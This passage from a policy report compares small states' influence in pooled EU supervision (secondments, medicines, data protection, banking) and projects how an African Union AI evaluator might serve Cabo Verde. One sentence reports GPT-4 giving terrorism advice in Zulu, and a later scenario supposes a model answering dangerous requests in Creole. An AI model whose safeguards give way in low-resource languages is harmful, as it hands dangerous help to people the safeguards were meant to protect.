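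The authority may be unable to hire a replacement even if it has the money, because few good testers want a two-year job that ends when the seconded expert returns. It can recall the expert with three months' notice, or immediately if its essential interests require it. This makes the risk more manageable, although a national emergency involving AI might also be when Estonia most wants someone in Brussels.

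The 2008 rules include a cheaper option, which lets national officials spend three to five months at the Commission for professional training. The employer pays the salary and the Commission pays no allowances. Five months is long enough to learn how the AI Office works and whom to call there, but probably too short to follow an evaluation from the first plan to the final decision. Trainees may attend meetings unless they are restricted or confidential, but the most interesting meetings about models are likely to be confidential, so trainees might miss what a small authority most needs to understand.

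### Whose interests seconded experts serve

Officials in international organisations sometimes worry that governments use their seconded staff as "Trojan horses", as Trondal, Murdoch and Geys put it in *The Autonomy of National officials in the European Commission*. Research on seconded experts suggests that a small state hoping to gain influence this way would mostly be disappointed.

The most detailed study, *The Compound Machinery of Government* (Trondal, van den Berg and Suvarierol, 2008), combined three surveys, with 169 replies, and 50 interviews. The first survey covered experts from Nordic countries, mostly Swedes and Norwegians. The second covered Dutch experts working at the Commission, and the third covered Dutch experts who had returned home. In the table, the answers on loyalty and contacts describe each person's job at the time of the survey, which for the third group was the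 job they held after returning.

| | Nordic experts at the Commission | Dutch experts at the Commission | Dutch experts after their return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of replies | 72 | 46 | 51 |
| Thought that seconded experts act as independent experts | 74% | 94% | 86% |
| Thought that they act as representatives of their states | 6% | 2% | 7% |
| Felt fairly or very loyal to the Commission as a whole | 69% | 70% | 42% |
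| Felt fairly or very loyal to their national government | 5% | 13% | 45% |
| Had at least weekly contact with home ministries in the same field | 6% | 51% | 73% |

The experts' loyalties seem to have depended on where they were working. While they were in Brussels, they felt closest to their own unit in the Commission, even though their governments paid them. The Dutch experts who had gone home reported more loyalty to their own government and less to the Commission. These were different people, so the figures do not show how any individual's loyalties changed, but the interviews support the same interpretation.

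Many governments also made little effort to use their experts. Several interviewees said that their home ministries rarely contacted them, a complaint that Trondal and colleagues sum up as "out of sight, out of mind". One Dutch official sent a newsletter home, but senior managers showed little interest. Another recalled that the Dutch government had told its civil servants to avoid him when they visited Brussels, in case he passed on confidential information.

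Dutch and Scandinavian interviewees thought that France made much more deliberate use of its seconded experts, and a Swedish government agency found that the British did too. One Dutch expert also said that Ireland kept in close contact with its nationals in the Commission. This evidence is mostly hearsay from other countries, but the Irish example suggests that a small country can organise such contacts if it wants to.

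A few interviews show how an expert could influence policy without taking orders. Commission colleagues asked one Dutch expert early on whether a proposal would survive in the Netherlands. Another received documents from his own ministry and criticised them before the Commission could reject them. An Estonian expert at the AI Office might similarly warn colleagues that a test ignored Russian-speaking users in Estonia, or tell the Estonian government that a public request for an investigation lacked the evidence the office normally expects. Any such advice to the government would have to stop well short of disclosing what was in a case file.

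The 2008 study covered a small part of the secondment system. In early 2011, Trondal, Murdoch and Geys ran a larger survey, writing to all 1,098 national experts then seconded to the Commission and receiving about 400 replies (36%). They asked the experts how far they felt they represented the Commission in their daily work, and how far they felt they represented their home government. They then subtracted the second score from the first to measure which way each expert leaned. They did the same for the weight experts gave to each side's interests when making a proposal. On both measures, experts tended to lean towards the Commission.

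The survey also tested the "revolving door" idea, that people who expect to return home will avoid upsetting their future bosses, and found only weak support for it. How the Commission treated its experts seemed to matter more. Those who felt they were treated the same as permanent staff behaved more like Commission officials. This creates a dilemma for a small state, because the expert with full access to the AI Office's work would learn the most but might also be the least inclined to press the home government's case.

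Murdoch, Trondal and Geys (2016) found in *Representative bureaucracy and seconded national government officials in the European Commission* that experts from countries that prefer national to European powers were more likely to see themselves as representatives of their government. If Thorhallsson is right that small states favour strong common bodies, their experts may be less likely than most to act as their governments' representatives in the AI Office. The 2016 study did not test this, and attitudes to the EU vary a lot among the seven.

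### How far these surveys apply to AI

All of these studies rely on what experts said about themselves or about colleagues like them. Any expert who took instructions from home had an obvious reason not to admit it, since the rules forbid it. Trondal, van den Berg and Suvarierol acknowledge that experts may have underreported their role as national representatives. They also point out that people who apply to work in Brussels may have favoured the EU from the start, in which case the Commission changed their loyalties less than the figures suggest.

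Nearly two-thirds of the experts did not reply to the 2011 survey. If the most nationally minded were the least willing to answer questions about loyalty, the results would overstate attachment to the Commission. Experts from federal states felt less attached to both sides than those from unitary states, but a comparison of large and small states would have been more useful here. The 2008 sample included none of the seven small states, and Iceland, the only country of similar size, supplied two replies.

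The surveys are also old. The Nordic one dates from 2004, twenty years before the AI Office existed, and the UK was still an EU member when all of them were carried out. Few of the experts can have handled anything like a model that helps people break into computer systems. Stricter secrecy around such work would probably further weaken experts' contact with their home governments. But governments may care far more about a dangerous AI model than about most of the files their experts handled in 2004, and so stay in closer touch.

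Secondment could also work differently for small administrations. In an authority of forty people, everyone knows the colleague who went to Brussels, so that person may be harder to forget than a Dutch official from a large ministry. The expert will also return to the same few managers, which could make the revolving door between Brussels and the home authority matter more. Nobody seems to have tested either possibility with staff who work on AI.

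Despite these weaknesses, the survey results are consistent with the formal rules and with what experts said in long interviews. A small state that seconds an official to the AI Office should not expect that person to act as its delegate.

### Influence in Brussels or knowledge at home

An expert who has returned from secondment may be more useful to a small authority than one still serving. Someone with two years' experience of evaluations can tell whether a report describes a serious test, which figures are missing and whom to ask for them. That reduces the authority's dependence a little, even if it still cannot run the test itself. It may also increase the state's influence, because a former insider is well placed to make the early contacts and technical arguments that Panke found effective.

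The rules limit what the expert can bring back. The duty of discretion continues after the secondment ends, so the expert cannot hand over a company's secrets or the details of an unfinished case. The EU also owns the rights to anything the expert produced during the secondment, presumably including the code for a test. An Estonian who wrote a set of Estonian test questions in Brussels might need the Commission's permission to use it in Tallinn, although the authority there could still write a new set using the expert's skills.

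Contacts may also fade. In the 2008 study, only 22% of the returned Dutch experts still had weekly contact with colleagues in the Commission, and many interviewees thought their employers had missed an opportunity. AI specialists also have a financial reason to leave their home authority, because a tester with two years at the AI Office could probably earn several times as much at an AI company. If the tester left, the authority with ten specialists would have spent at least €120,000 on the secondment and would have nine specialists remaining.

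The Netherlands eventually appointed someone at its permanent representation to look after the careers of Dutch officials in Brussels, and the experts there reported more contact as a result. A small authority could do something similar for very little money. The Commission may give seconded experts up to two days' special leave a year to visit their employer, if the employer asks. An Estonian authority could use those days, add a regular call about general methods, and agree before the expert leaves which job they would return to.

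## How small states have fared in other shared EU supervision

The EU also pools supervision of medicines, personal data and banks. National agencies do the scientific work on medicines, one national authority leads each large data protection case, and the European Central Bank (ECB) takes the main decisions on the biggest banks. AI model evaluation most resembles bank supervision, where a small state had the least control over the outcome.

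### Medicines: a lead role that any state can win

A company that wants to sell a new medicine throughout the EU can apply once, to the European Medicines Agency. The agency organises the assessment, but scientists from the national agencies carry it out. Every member state has a seat on the committee for human medicines, which appoints one member to lead each assessment (the rapporteur) and usually a second to co-lead it. Their teams study the company's trial data and write the reports that the committee discusses. According to *Assessing the credibility of a drug's effects*, the assessment typically takes three rounds and about a year, after which the Commission gives formal approval.

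Under the European Medicines Agency's *Procedural advice* (2025) on choosing leads, members volunteer for the medicines they want and the chair decides who leads. The criteria include the team's scientific competence, experience with similar medicines and ability to deliver reports on time, but not the country's population. A lead can recruit assessors from other countries and share the fee with their agencies, so a Maltese lead doesn't need to find every specialist in Malta.

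Denmark, which belongs to the second group of states with about 4 to 6 million residents, has done well under these rules. It had 14 of the 235 lead and co-lead roles for human medicines in 2024 and 7 of 103 in the first half of 2025, according to the Danish Medicines Agency's *Centralised authorisation procedure 2025* (2025). That is 6 to 7% of the roles, while Denmark has about 1.3% of the EU's residents. The agency publishes these figures because it wants "the greatest possible influence" on decisions about new medicines, and it evidently sees lead roles as the way to get it.

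The seven small states are less prominent, but most of them take part. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia appear on the map of assessments of new human medicines in the European Medicines Agency's *Annual Report 2024*, while Luxembourg and Cyprus do not. Some of the five may only have supplied assessors to another country's team. But at least four of the seven led or co-led some work that year. Latvia, Lithuania and Malta did so in the safety monitoring of new medicines, and Slovenia did so for a veterinary medicine. Iceland, which has fewer people than Malta, also led or co-led safety monitoring work.

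Specialising should help a small agency, because the criteria favour knowledge of a particular field. When a second company applies to sell a generic version of the same active substance, the committee also gives priority to the lead who handled the first generic, so an agency that knows one substance well can keep getting work on it. But the published counts do not break the roles down by field, so they do not show whether Latvia won its role through special expertise or because larger agencies were busy.

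Lead roles also bring in money. National agencies received €234.67 million for their assessments in 2025, a third more than the year before, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Key figures in 2025*. The payments equalled almost 39% of the European agency's revenue. They help national agencies pay for specialists whom a small health ministry might not otherwise employ. *Towards a Unified European View of Clinical Evidence* argues that this division of work has answered early fears that central assessment would weaken national expertise.

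The work can still strain a small agency. Companies often apply later than planned, and Ganan Jimenez warns in *Update on Rapporteur appointments* that delays hurt agencies that have already set staff aside. About 8% of lead appointments changed between January and August 2024, twice the 2023 rate. A Council of the EU paper on agencies' costs gives reasons for adding 20% to the estimates, including keeping expertise at smaller agencies.

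States without a lead role can still check the lead countries' work. When two other countries lead an assessment, for example, the Dutch medicines board evaluates both the medicine and their reports before the committee meets. Malta also sits on the committee, but there are more than a hundred applications a year, and a small agency can recheck only a few of them.

Small states have influence in EU medicines supervision because expertise is scarce and any of them can win a lead role. Good AI model testers are even harder to find than medicines assessors, but no national authority can apply to lead a model evaluation.

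The medicines model would suit reviewing AI companies' documents better than running hacking tests. Medicines assessors mostly examine evidence that the company has supplied, which five capable people can do in Valletta. AI companies that sign the Code of Practice also have to document their own safety tests, and a small authority could lead the review of those documents. The hacking tests would be harder for it to take over because of the equipment and security they require.

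### Data protection: the firms next door and a vote that binds

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, a company active in several member states deals mainly with the authority of the country where it has its main EU establishment. That lead authority investigates and drafts a decision for the whole Union. According to The Jordan Times' *Ireland fines WhatsApp for breaching EU privacy laws*, Ireland led the case against WhatsApp because Facebook, which owns WhatsApp, has its European headquarters there. Apple, Google and Twitter also have regional headquarters in Ireland, according to Space Daily's *Ireland fines WhatsApp 225 mn euros for breaching EU privacy laws*. Amazon has its European headquarters in Luxembourg.

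Companies put their headquarters in these countries for reasons unrelated to the data protection authorities, such as tax, but this gave the authorities a great deal of power. In July 2021 Luxembourg fined Amazon €746 million, a record at the time, according to TechHQ's *Why did the EU issue a €225 million GDPR fine to Whatsapp?* That is about sixty times the 2025 budget of Luxembourg's authority, the CNPD. Latvia and Slovenia have the same legal status but a much smaller role because they have no such headquarters.

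The lead authority does not always make the final decision. The WhatsApp case began in 2018 after complaints about how the company handled personal data. The Irish regulator examined whether WhatsApp had told people clearly enough what it did with their data, including what it shared with other Facebook companies. It issued a draft decision in December 2020, according to Scottish Legal News' *Record €225m GDPR fine imposed on WhatsApp*, and proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million.

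Eight other authorities objected to Ireland's draft. BIIA's *Ireland fines WhatsApp 225 million euros after EDPB intervenes* reports that they considered the fine too low for the seriousness of the breaches and the number of people affected. They also disputed other parts of the draft. Ireland could not reach agreement with them, so on 3 June 2021 it referred the dispute to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The authorities decide such cases there by a two-thirds majority, or by a simple majority if they miss the deadline, and each member state has one vote.

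The EDPB adopted a binding decision on 28 July. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Summary of Decision* (2022), the decision contained "a clear instruction" to reassess and increase the fine. Ireland then fined WhatsApp €225 million, at least four and a half times what it had first proposed. The €90 million portion for breaching the GDPR's basic principles alone exceeded the original proposal. Humphries (2021) reported in *Irish data privacy watchdog fines WhatsApp 225 million euros* that WhatsApp called the penalty "entirely disproportionate" and announced an appeal.

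Despite the result for Ireland, this procedure gives small states influence over other authorities' decisions. Eight authorities objected to the WhatsApp draft, but one objection would have been enough. If Latvia alone makes a relevant and reasoned objection, the lead authority must either accept it or refer it to the EDPB, where Latvia and Germany have equal votes and the decision is binding.

Shared supervision also has drawbacks for small states. Latvian users had to wait about three years for Ireland to finish, and their own authority could do little to speed it up. A small lead authority can also be outvoted, and then have to issue a decision it disagreed with and defend it in its own courts. This happened to Ireland and could as easily happen to Luxembourg.

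Neither of these sources of influence exists in AI model evaluation. When an American company puts its European office in Dublin or Luxembourg, the authority there gains no power over the company's models. Member states have equal votes on the AI Board, but the Board only gives advice.

The eight authorities could challenge Ireland's draft with legal arguments and a written case file. Even if AI supervision copied the binding vote, a government that thought the AI Office had wrongly cleared a model would need test results that it has no right to see.

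### Banking: decided in Frankfurt, wound up in Riga

Since November 2014 the ECB has directly supervised the most important banks in the euro area. Most qualify because of their size, but the ECB normally also supervises the three most significant banks in each country, however small they are. This is how it came to supervise ABLV, one of Latvia's largest banks, which had assets of less than €4 billion. A German bank of that size would ordinarily have stayed with its national supervisor.

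On 13 February 2018 the US Treasury proposed to cut the Latvian bank ABLV off from the American financial system. It accused the bank of large-scale money laundering, some of it for people connected with North Korea's weapons programme. ABLV denied this, but customers rushed to withdraw their money and the bank could no longer obtain dollars. Within a week the ECB told Latvia's financial regulator to freeze ABLV's payments, which it did. On 23 February the ECB concluded the bank was failing or likely to fail. The EU's Single Resolution Board, which handles failing banks, decided that a rescue under EU rules was not in the public interest, so ABLV would be wound up under Latvian law.

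Latvia had a say in this, because national supervisors each have a vote on the ECB's supervisory board and their staff work alongside ECB staff in the teams that supervise individual banks. But it had no veto, and it was left with most of the consequences. Its regulator had to oversee the liquidation, and its deposit guarantee fund had to compensate insured customers because the EU has no common deposit insurance.

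The ECB had reached the same conclusion about ABLV's subsidiary in Luxembourg, but in March 2018 a Luxembourg court refused to put the subsidiary into liquidation and suspended its payments instead. The subsidiary still ended in liquidation later. Luxembourg's courts controlled one step of the process, which delayed the liquidation but gave the country no control over the ECB's assessment.

ABLV's collapse shows how little time a small state may have to influence a central decision in an emergency. Ten days passed between the American announcement and the ECB's conclusion, three days more than the seven days' notice that AI Board members normally get for their papers. It would be unfair to blame pooled supervision for the collapse, because the crisis began in Washington and checking banks for money laundering was still a national task. Latvia's regulator had fined ABLV about €3 million for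 failings in this area in 2016, but that did not solve the problem. A purely national supervisor would have faced the same American measure with fewer resources.

The mixed team probably helped Latvia most, since Latvian officials knew the bank and could explain the local market to colleagues from Frankfurt. AI model evaluation has no guaranteed equivalent. If the Commission ordered a company to withdraw a model that Latvian hospitals relied on, Latvia would have to deal with the disruption without having had a vote on the decision, whereas it had one vote on ABLV.

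### Who gets what they want in the Council

Political scientists have measured more systematically how small states do when governments negotiate EU laws in the Council. Golub's *How the European Union does not work* uses data on 162 disputed issues in 66 Commission proposals from 1999 to 2001, when the EU had fifteen members. Experts placed each government's preferred outcome and the final result on a scale from 0 to 100, and used the same range to rate how much each government cared about the issue. Golub calculates a government's loss on an issue by multiplying the distance between what it wanted and what it got by how much it cared.

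One dispute was over whether honey labels had to say where the honey came from. On a scale from 0 (no mention of origin) to 100 (naming the region), the final rule came out at 80. That was 60 points from what Germany wanted and 20 from what Portugal wanted, but Portugal's loss could still be larger because it cared a lot about the issue and Germany hardly cared. If Germany rated the issue's importance at 10 and Portugal at 90 (numbers invented for this example), multiplying distance by importance would give a loss of 600 for Germany and 1,800 for Portugal.

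Golub then compared each of the four large states with each of the eleven smaller ones, issue by issue. The large state did not do significantly better in any of the 44 pairings, and it did worse in several.

| Large state | Smaller states that did significantly better | Added when missing positions are estimated |
|---|---|---|
| France | Denmark, Finland, Ireland, Sweden | Austria, Luxembourg |
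| Germany | Finland | Austria, Luxembourg, Sweden |
| Italy | Finland, Sweden | Ireland, Luxembourg |
| United Kingdom | none | none |

Governments did not take a position on every issue. The middle column leaves those cases out, and the last column fills them in with estimates. Luxembourg was the only one of today's seven small states that was already a member, and all three of its wins depend on the estimates. The study's "smaller" states include Sweden and the Netherlands, so the result is good evidence that size does not guarantee success, but little evidence about Malta.

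Earlier researchers used the same data and mostly found that governments did about equally well. Golub gives two reasons why his results differ. Most of them measured plain distance, which would make Germany the loser on honey. They also compared each country's average with its margin of error, instead of comparing countries issue by issue, and so missed consistent gaps. His own measure favours governments that care about few issues, since indifference keeps their losses low. But France and Germany still did badly after he allowed for how often each state took a position.

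The smaller states had an advantage under qualified majority voting but not when decisions had to be unanimous. That is mildly encouraging for small states on the AI Act's committee, which also uses a qualified majority. Neither negotiating skill nor closeness to the Commission's position had a significant effect. These results fit poorly with the idea that small states succeed through good arguments and early contacts in Brussels, although experts' ratings of skill may be too crude to settle the matter.

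A more basic objection is that a state can get what it wants without having influence. *Are some states luckier than others in the Council* examines a later and larger set of negotiations and finds that some governments regularly start closer to the others' positions, which seems to benefit smaller states. Brown (2013) suggests that smaller states may be more willing to adapt. France can hope to turn its national policy into EU law, but Luxembourg has little chance of doing so and may choose a position that others already accept.

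This objection is close to decisive for AI testing. A government with no testers of its own may well adopt the Commission's draft as its position. If the draft then passes unchanged, Golub's formula gives that government a loss of zero, so it would look like the most successful state even though it had changed nothing in the text.

By contrast, the political scientist Jonas Tallberg argued in *Bargaining power in the European Council* (SIEPS, 2007) that power among the national leaders who meet there rests mainly on the resources of their states. He interviewed former leaders, ministers and senior officials for the study. *Union within the Union* (Marini, 2007) reported his finding that France, Germany and the UK had gained influence as the EU grew, because the larger membership encouraged them to strike deals among themselves. Some small countries benefited from their leaders' personal charisma.

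These findings are compatible. Tallberg asked people who they thought had power when leaders bargain over the largest political questions, often without a vote, whereas Golub measured results on ordinary laws. The AI committee's work on testing rules is more like ordinary legislation. A decision about whether to test a particular model resembles neither, since governments do not bargain over it.

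### Why AI may be different

These comparisons may not apply well to AI, mainly because companies outside the EU make most of the leading models and the Commission alone enforces the rules for those models. In medicines, data protection and banking, small states had influence because a national authority had something that shared supervision needed, such as a team of assessors, legal responsibility for a company or knowledge of a local bank. Authorities in small states such as Latvia and Malta have nothing similar for a model built in the United States.

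The Commission's monopoly on enforcement matters more than where the models come from. WhatsApp and Amazon are also American, and Ireland and Luxembourg gained power over them only because the GDPR gives that power to the country where a company has its European base. The AI Act could have done the same. That would not have helped most small states, which would have depended on Ireland instead of the Commission, although they might have had a binding vote on the result.

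But foreign production does weaken the EU as a whole. A medicine needs approval before it goes on sale, and a bank needs a licence before it opens. An AI company, however, can release a model elsewhere first and offer it to Europeans later, as the wait for access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 showed. A small state gains little from more influence over shared supervision when the whole EU is waiting for the company to offer access.

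In EU medicines supervision, specialist knowledge helps national regulators win lead roles. The closest equivalent small states have in AI supervision is knowledge of their own languages. But the AI Office can hire a Maltese speaker directly, which would improve its tests in Maltese without giving Malta's government any more say over later ones.

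## What would change in the African Union

The African Union (AU) has 55 member states with about 1.5 billion residents, and no common body tests AI models for them. About fourteen of its members have fewer than 3 million residents, the threshold for a small state in the EU. They range in size from Seychelles, with about 130,000 people, to the Gambia, and together they have less than 1.5% of Africa's population.

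These states have at least as much reason as Latvia to worry about how models behave in their languages. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) points out that models make more false claims in African languages than in English, and that users can get round the safeguards more easily. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave advice on committing terrorism when asked in Zulu. AI companies have some commercial reason to fix this for Zulu, which has more than ten million native speakers, but much less reason to test their models in Cape Verdean Creole, which has about a million.

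### What exists and what is still a plan

In its *Continental AI Strategy* (2024), the African Union (AU) planned to create an AI advisory board and designate a centre of excellence on AI safety and security by the end of 2026. The centre would analyse risks to infrastructure, political systems and democratic institutions. The AU will review the strategy in 2027 and start its main projects in 2028.

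Progress looks slow. In its *Communiqué* (2026), issued in April, the African Union Peace and Security Council told the AU Commission only to "explore" setting up an African Centre of Excellence on AI. The centre would do research, coordinate policy and train officials, but the text does not mention testing models.

| Body | Task | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AU AI Advisory Group on Governance, Peace and Security | five members, one per region, advise on AI and security | operating |
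| Africa AI Council | 15 members recommend AI policy | operating, outside the AU |
| Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute | national AI work | operating |
| Rwanda's national AI agency | national AI work | approved in June |
| AU centre on AI safety and security | analysis of risks | planned |
| African Centre of Excellence on AI | research, advice and training | under study |
| Network of national AI centres | a common African position | proposed |

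The Africa AI Council belongs to Smart Africa, an alliance of about 40 African countries, although the AU Commission helped select its members. In March, *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting* (Wolfenden, 2026) reported that the council had met in person for the first time at a trade fair in Barcelona. The council has working groups on infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance, according to *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (Africapreneurs, 2026). None focuses on model testing, though the governance group could take it up. The AI Leaders Collective will bring in outside specialists for short projects on single questions. Such a project could help plan a testing centre but could not replace one.

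According to the University of Cape Town's *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute in 2025, and only Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, Rwanda and South Africa showed meaningful activity on AI safety. Kenya is a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, which began work in November 2024, so Wiaterek and colleagues go too far in describing Africa as excluded from the network's discussions. But Kenya does not speak for the other 54 AU members there, whereas the European Commission represents the whole EU.

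### African arguments for and against a common body

Wiaterek and colleagues argue for pooling AI expertise on practical grounds. Building national AI governance can take two years or more, and few African governments have the specialists to start. A regional team of experts could begin sooner and check whether models on sale in Africa meet safety standards. Once countries had their own testers, the team would become a forum for comparing methods. The proposal is attractive for small states because pooling is meant to help them build national skills, though Seychelles might never build a national team and so keep relying on the regional one.

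"We need an African AI agency," Lassina Zerbo, a former prime minister of Burkina Faso, told a security forum in Togo in October 2025, as Zawya's *Africa's AI dilemma fuels demand for a continental watchdog* reported. Zerbo used to run the organisation that monitors nuclear tests, which offers its data to every member state, whatever its size. If an African AI agency shared its test results in the same way, Cabo Verde would have more access to such results than the AI Act guarantees Estonia. But the agency would need a company's cooperation to test an unreleased model, whereas a seismometer can detect a nuclear explosion without the consent of whoever made the bomb.

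Another argument for a common body is bargaining power. TechTrendsKE's *There Is Momentum for an African AI Authority* reports that speakers at the same forum described Africa's data as something governments could use in negotiations with foreign companies if they worked together. A company could easily ignore a request from Seychelles but would find it harder to refuse one from 55 governments. For this to work, those governments would have to agree to withhold something the company wants, and any of them could make a separate deal.

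Some policymakers and experts say that the AU is trying to regulate something Africa does not own, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Infrastructure a must to boost Africa’s artificial intelligence sovereignty*. The institute, based in South Africa, argues that power stations, data centres and internet connections must come first. Africa generates about 3% of the world's electricity. The lack of infrastructure is a serious objection to building large models in Africa but a weaker one to testing them, because a small team in Praia, the capital of Cabo Verde, can question a chatbot in Creole with laptops and a reliable connection.

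A harder objection is that Africa already has too many AI initiatives with too little support. Dersso and Habu (2026), analysts based in Ethiopia, warn in *From Optimism to AI Realism* of fragmented policy inside the AU and call for one framework across its institutions. Since then, Whitehead (2026), in *New Continental Council to Scrutinise AI’s Impact on Democracy in Africa*, has reported on another advisory council. The Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* adds that regional frameworks need strong national institutions to support them. A continental evaluator might find a model unsafe and send its report to a ministry with nobody to act on it. These objections favour starting with a small testing team inside an existing body.

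### Equal votes and weak obligations

The AU's highest body, the Assembly of heads of state, decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority. That means 37 votes when all 55 members can vote, though the AU suspends members after coups. Each state has one vote, whatever its population, so the fourteen small states hold a quarter of the votes and could block a decision if five others joined them. The seven small EU states hold about the same share on the AI Board, but that board is only advisory.

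An equal vote gives a small state less influence if other members can ignore the result. AU regulations and directives bind members, but recommendations and declarations do not. The Assembly can punish a state that defies its decisions, but no AU body regularly takes governments to court for breaking AU law, as the European Commission does in the EU. In 2016, for example, AU leaders agreed to fund the Union through a 0.2% levy on imports, but *Financing the Union*, a later AU guide to the reform, lists only some members as collecting it. Others had begun preparing to, and the rest had yet to apply it.

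The AU's own Commission can also be slow to carry out decisions. Starting in July 2024, foreign ministers asked it three times for a study on letting members pay part of their dues in national currencies. In the African Union Executive Council's *Decisions* (2026), adopted in February, they complained that they had received neither the study nor a progress report.

A treaty could create firmer duties, but only for the states that ratify it. AU members adopted the Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data in 2014, but it took nine years to get the 15 ratifications needed to take effect. An evaluator with legal power over AI companies would probably need a treaty. The Assembly could create an advisory evaluator much faster, but companies could refuse its requests.

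### Who pays, and who gets the posts

The AU sorts its members into three tiers for their dues. Under a 2015 decision, the top tier contains economies with more than 4% of the continent's GDP, and the bottom tier contains those with 1% or less. For 2020 to 2022, the African Union's *Decision on the Scale of Assessment* required the top tier to pay 45.2% of the members' assessed budget, the middle tier 32.7% and the bottom tier 22.1%. Each country had to pay at least $350,000 and at most $35 million a year. Under those limits, Seychelles would pay at least $2.70 per resident, while Nigeria, with more than 230 million people, would pay at most about 15 cents.

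Outside donors pay more of the AU's budget than all its members together. The 2024 budget was $605.8 million, of which donors covered $370.1 million and members $200 million, according to Arbiterz's *AU Over-Reliance on External Funding*. If the older contribution tiers still applied, the largest economies paid about $90 million, or 15% of the total, compared with the donors' 61%. In 2025 the members paid all the AU's running costs but only 9% of its programme budget, below their 75% target.

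AU members are unlikely to pay for a continental copy of the UK's AI Security Institute, which would cost nearly $90 million a year, more than two-fifths of what they contributed in 2024. A team of thirty testers would be more realistic, and donors would probably pay for most of it. AU leaders wanted ministers to hold a special session on the Union's finances by November 2026, according to Amani Africa's *African Union’s financing envoy calls for financing sovereignty*. But AI would have to compete with peacekeeping and health for any new money.

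The AU also sets quotas to spread its staff posts among members. In February 2026 the Executive Council asked for regular reports on giving more posts to the least represented states, and for a full list of staff paid with money from outside Africa. Quotas would help Cabo Verde less in a small evaluator than across the whole AU, because an evaluator with thirty posts could not employ a national of each of the 55 members. A donor-funded project might also recruit on the donor's terms.

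### What small members got from shared health agencies

The closest African precedents for shared model testing are in health. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) began work in 2017 and serves every AU member. China paid for its headquarters building in Addis Ababa. Africa CDC chose five countries to host its first regional centres: Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria, Zambia and Gabon, a small state with about 2.5 million residents.

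Africa CDC declared mpox a continental emergency in August 2024 and lifted the declaration in January 2026. Africa CDC says AU leaders later praised both decisions. Such a warning is especially useful to a small country that cannot track an outbreak beyond its borders, and an African evaluator could issue similar warnings about AI models. However, the evidence about an AI model often belongs to its developer, whereas health workers can collect samples from patients without a drug company's permission.

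Africa CDC's finances are less encouraging. The AU's auditors lacked access to donor money outside the regular budget, so in February the Executive Council told the AU Commission to ask donors for that access. The council also wanted a formal investigation into partner funds, some of which were missing from the accounting system and had no supporting documents. A health ministry in Seychelles has little chance of tracing money that the AU's own auditors cannot trace.

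The African Medicines Agency is closer to a body that tests products. Its 2019 treaty took effect in November 2021, after fifteen countries had ratified it. Seychelles was among the early members, while Nigeria and South Africa were not. AU leaders chose Rwanda to host the agency in 2022, but its first director-general, from Ghana, was not appointed until 2025. European donors and the Gates Foundation had pledged more than €100 million for the agency and related work on African medicines regulation.

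Rwanda gained the most visible benefit, since hosting the medicines agency brings jobs and daily contact with its staff. Rwanda has about 14 million residents but pays dues in the bottom tier. Seychelles got a vote in the conference of member states and may receive assessments that it could hardly produce itself. Cabo Verde hosts neither health agency. The medicines agency's board has one seat per region for a national regulator, so Cabo Verde would share a seat with fourteen other West African states, including Nigeria.

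Both health agencies leave most decisions to governments. A national regulator can use the medicines agency's assessment of a drug and still refuse to license it. This gives a small state more freedom than small EU members have under the AI Act, but companies have less reason to fear the common assessor.

Mauritius, with about 1.3 million residents, may soon offer another precedent. It will host the Africa Credit Rating Agency, which is meant to make up for foreign agencies' poor knowledge of African economies, according to the World Economic Forum (2025). The launch was set for 5 October 2026 (Reuters, *African Union to launch African credit rating agency in October, adviser says*, 2026). A credit rater can learn a lot from public accounts, but an AI evaluator would have to test a model to learn how it behaves in Creole, because published information seldom shows this.

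### A projection for Cabo Verde

Africa has no such evaluator, so what follows is a projection. Suppose the AU Assembly creates one with thirty staff, funded mostly by donors, with one board member per region and no power over AI companies. Suppose also that officials in Cape Verde suspect that a popular model refuses dangerous requests in Portuguese but answers them in Cape Verdean Creole.

Cabo Verde could probably get the model tested if it was already on sale. It could write to the evaluator or ask West Africa's board member for support. The main obstacle would be the budget. If a donor had paid for tests of election disinformation in Swahili and Hausa, the evaluator might have no money left for Creole. The evaluator could not test an unreleased model unless the company agreed.

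Officials in Cabo Verde might have more influence over the method than their counterparts in Malta. Unlike the EU's AI Office, an African Union team of thirty could not hire speakers of every language it had to cover, so it would need people in Praia to write the questions and judge the answers. That influence would depend on Cabo Verde having people to spare. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, which covers the position in April 2026, lists neither Cabo Verde nor Seychelles among the countries with a national AI strategy. A university department could do the work without a national strategy, but it would need funding.

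Cabo Verde's access to the results would depend on how the evaluator got them. If its testers used ordinary accounts, the evaluator could send the government every question and answer. A company that offered deeper access would probably demand secrecy, and the evaluator might then share only a summary. Cabo Verde should therefore ask for a rule on sharing results before the evaluator signs its first agreement with a company.

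Cabo Verde could easily challenge the conclusion through the regional board member or at an AU meeting, where its vote would count as much as Nigeria's. But the challenge might achieve little, because the evaluator would not have to change its report unless its founding rules required it, and the company could ignore a corrected report as easily as the first one.

Cabo Verde could restrict the model at home, since the African Union has no equivalent of the AI Act to prevent it. The government could also warn the public or tell its own offices to stop using the chatbot. But a ban in a country of about half a million people would put little pressure on the company. The common report would make such a measure easier to justify, and a few larger neighbours might copy it.

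Cabo Verde would be better off with a pool than without one, because it would have evidence and some technical help. Compared with a small EU state, it would have more freedom and perhaps more say over the test questions, but much less chance of seeing a leading model before release or forcing a company to fix it.

### Would the largest members and the host take over?

Ethiopia, which has more than 130 million people and hosts the AU's headquarters, has a strong position. AU leaders made its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, their champion for AI. ENA's *Ethiopia Leads AU Push to Harness AI for Peace* (2026) reported that the Ethiopian foreign minister chaired the Peace and Security Council's April 2026 meeting on AI. The head of Ethiopia's AI institute briefed the members. The chair rotates every month, so Ethiopia held it by chance. But if the AU looked for a host with an existing institute,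 Ethiopia would be an obvious candidate.

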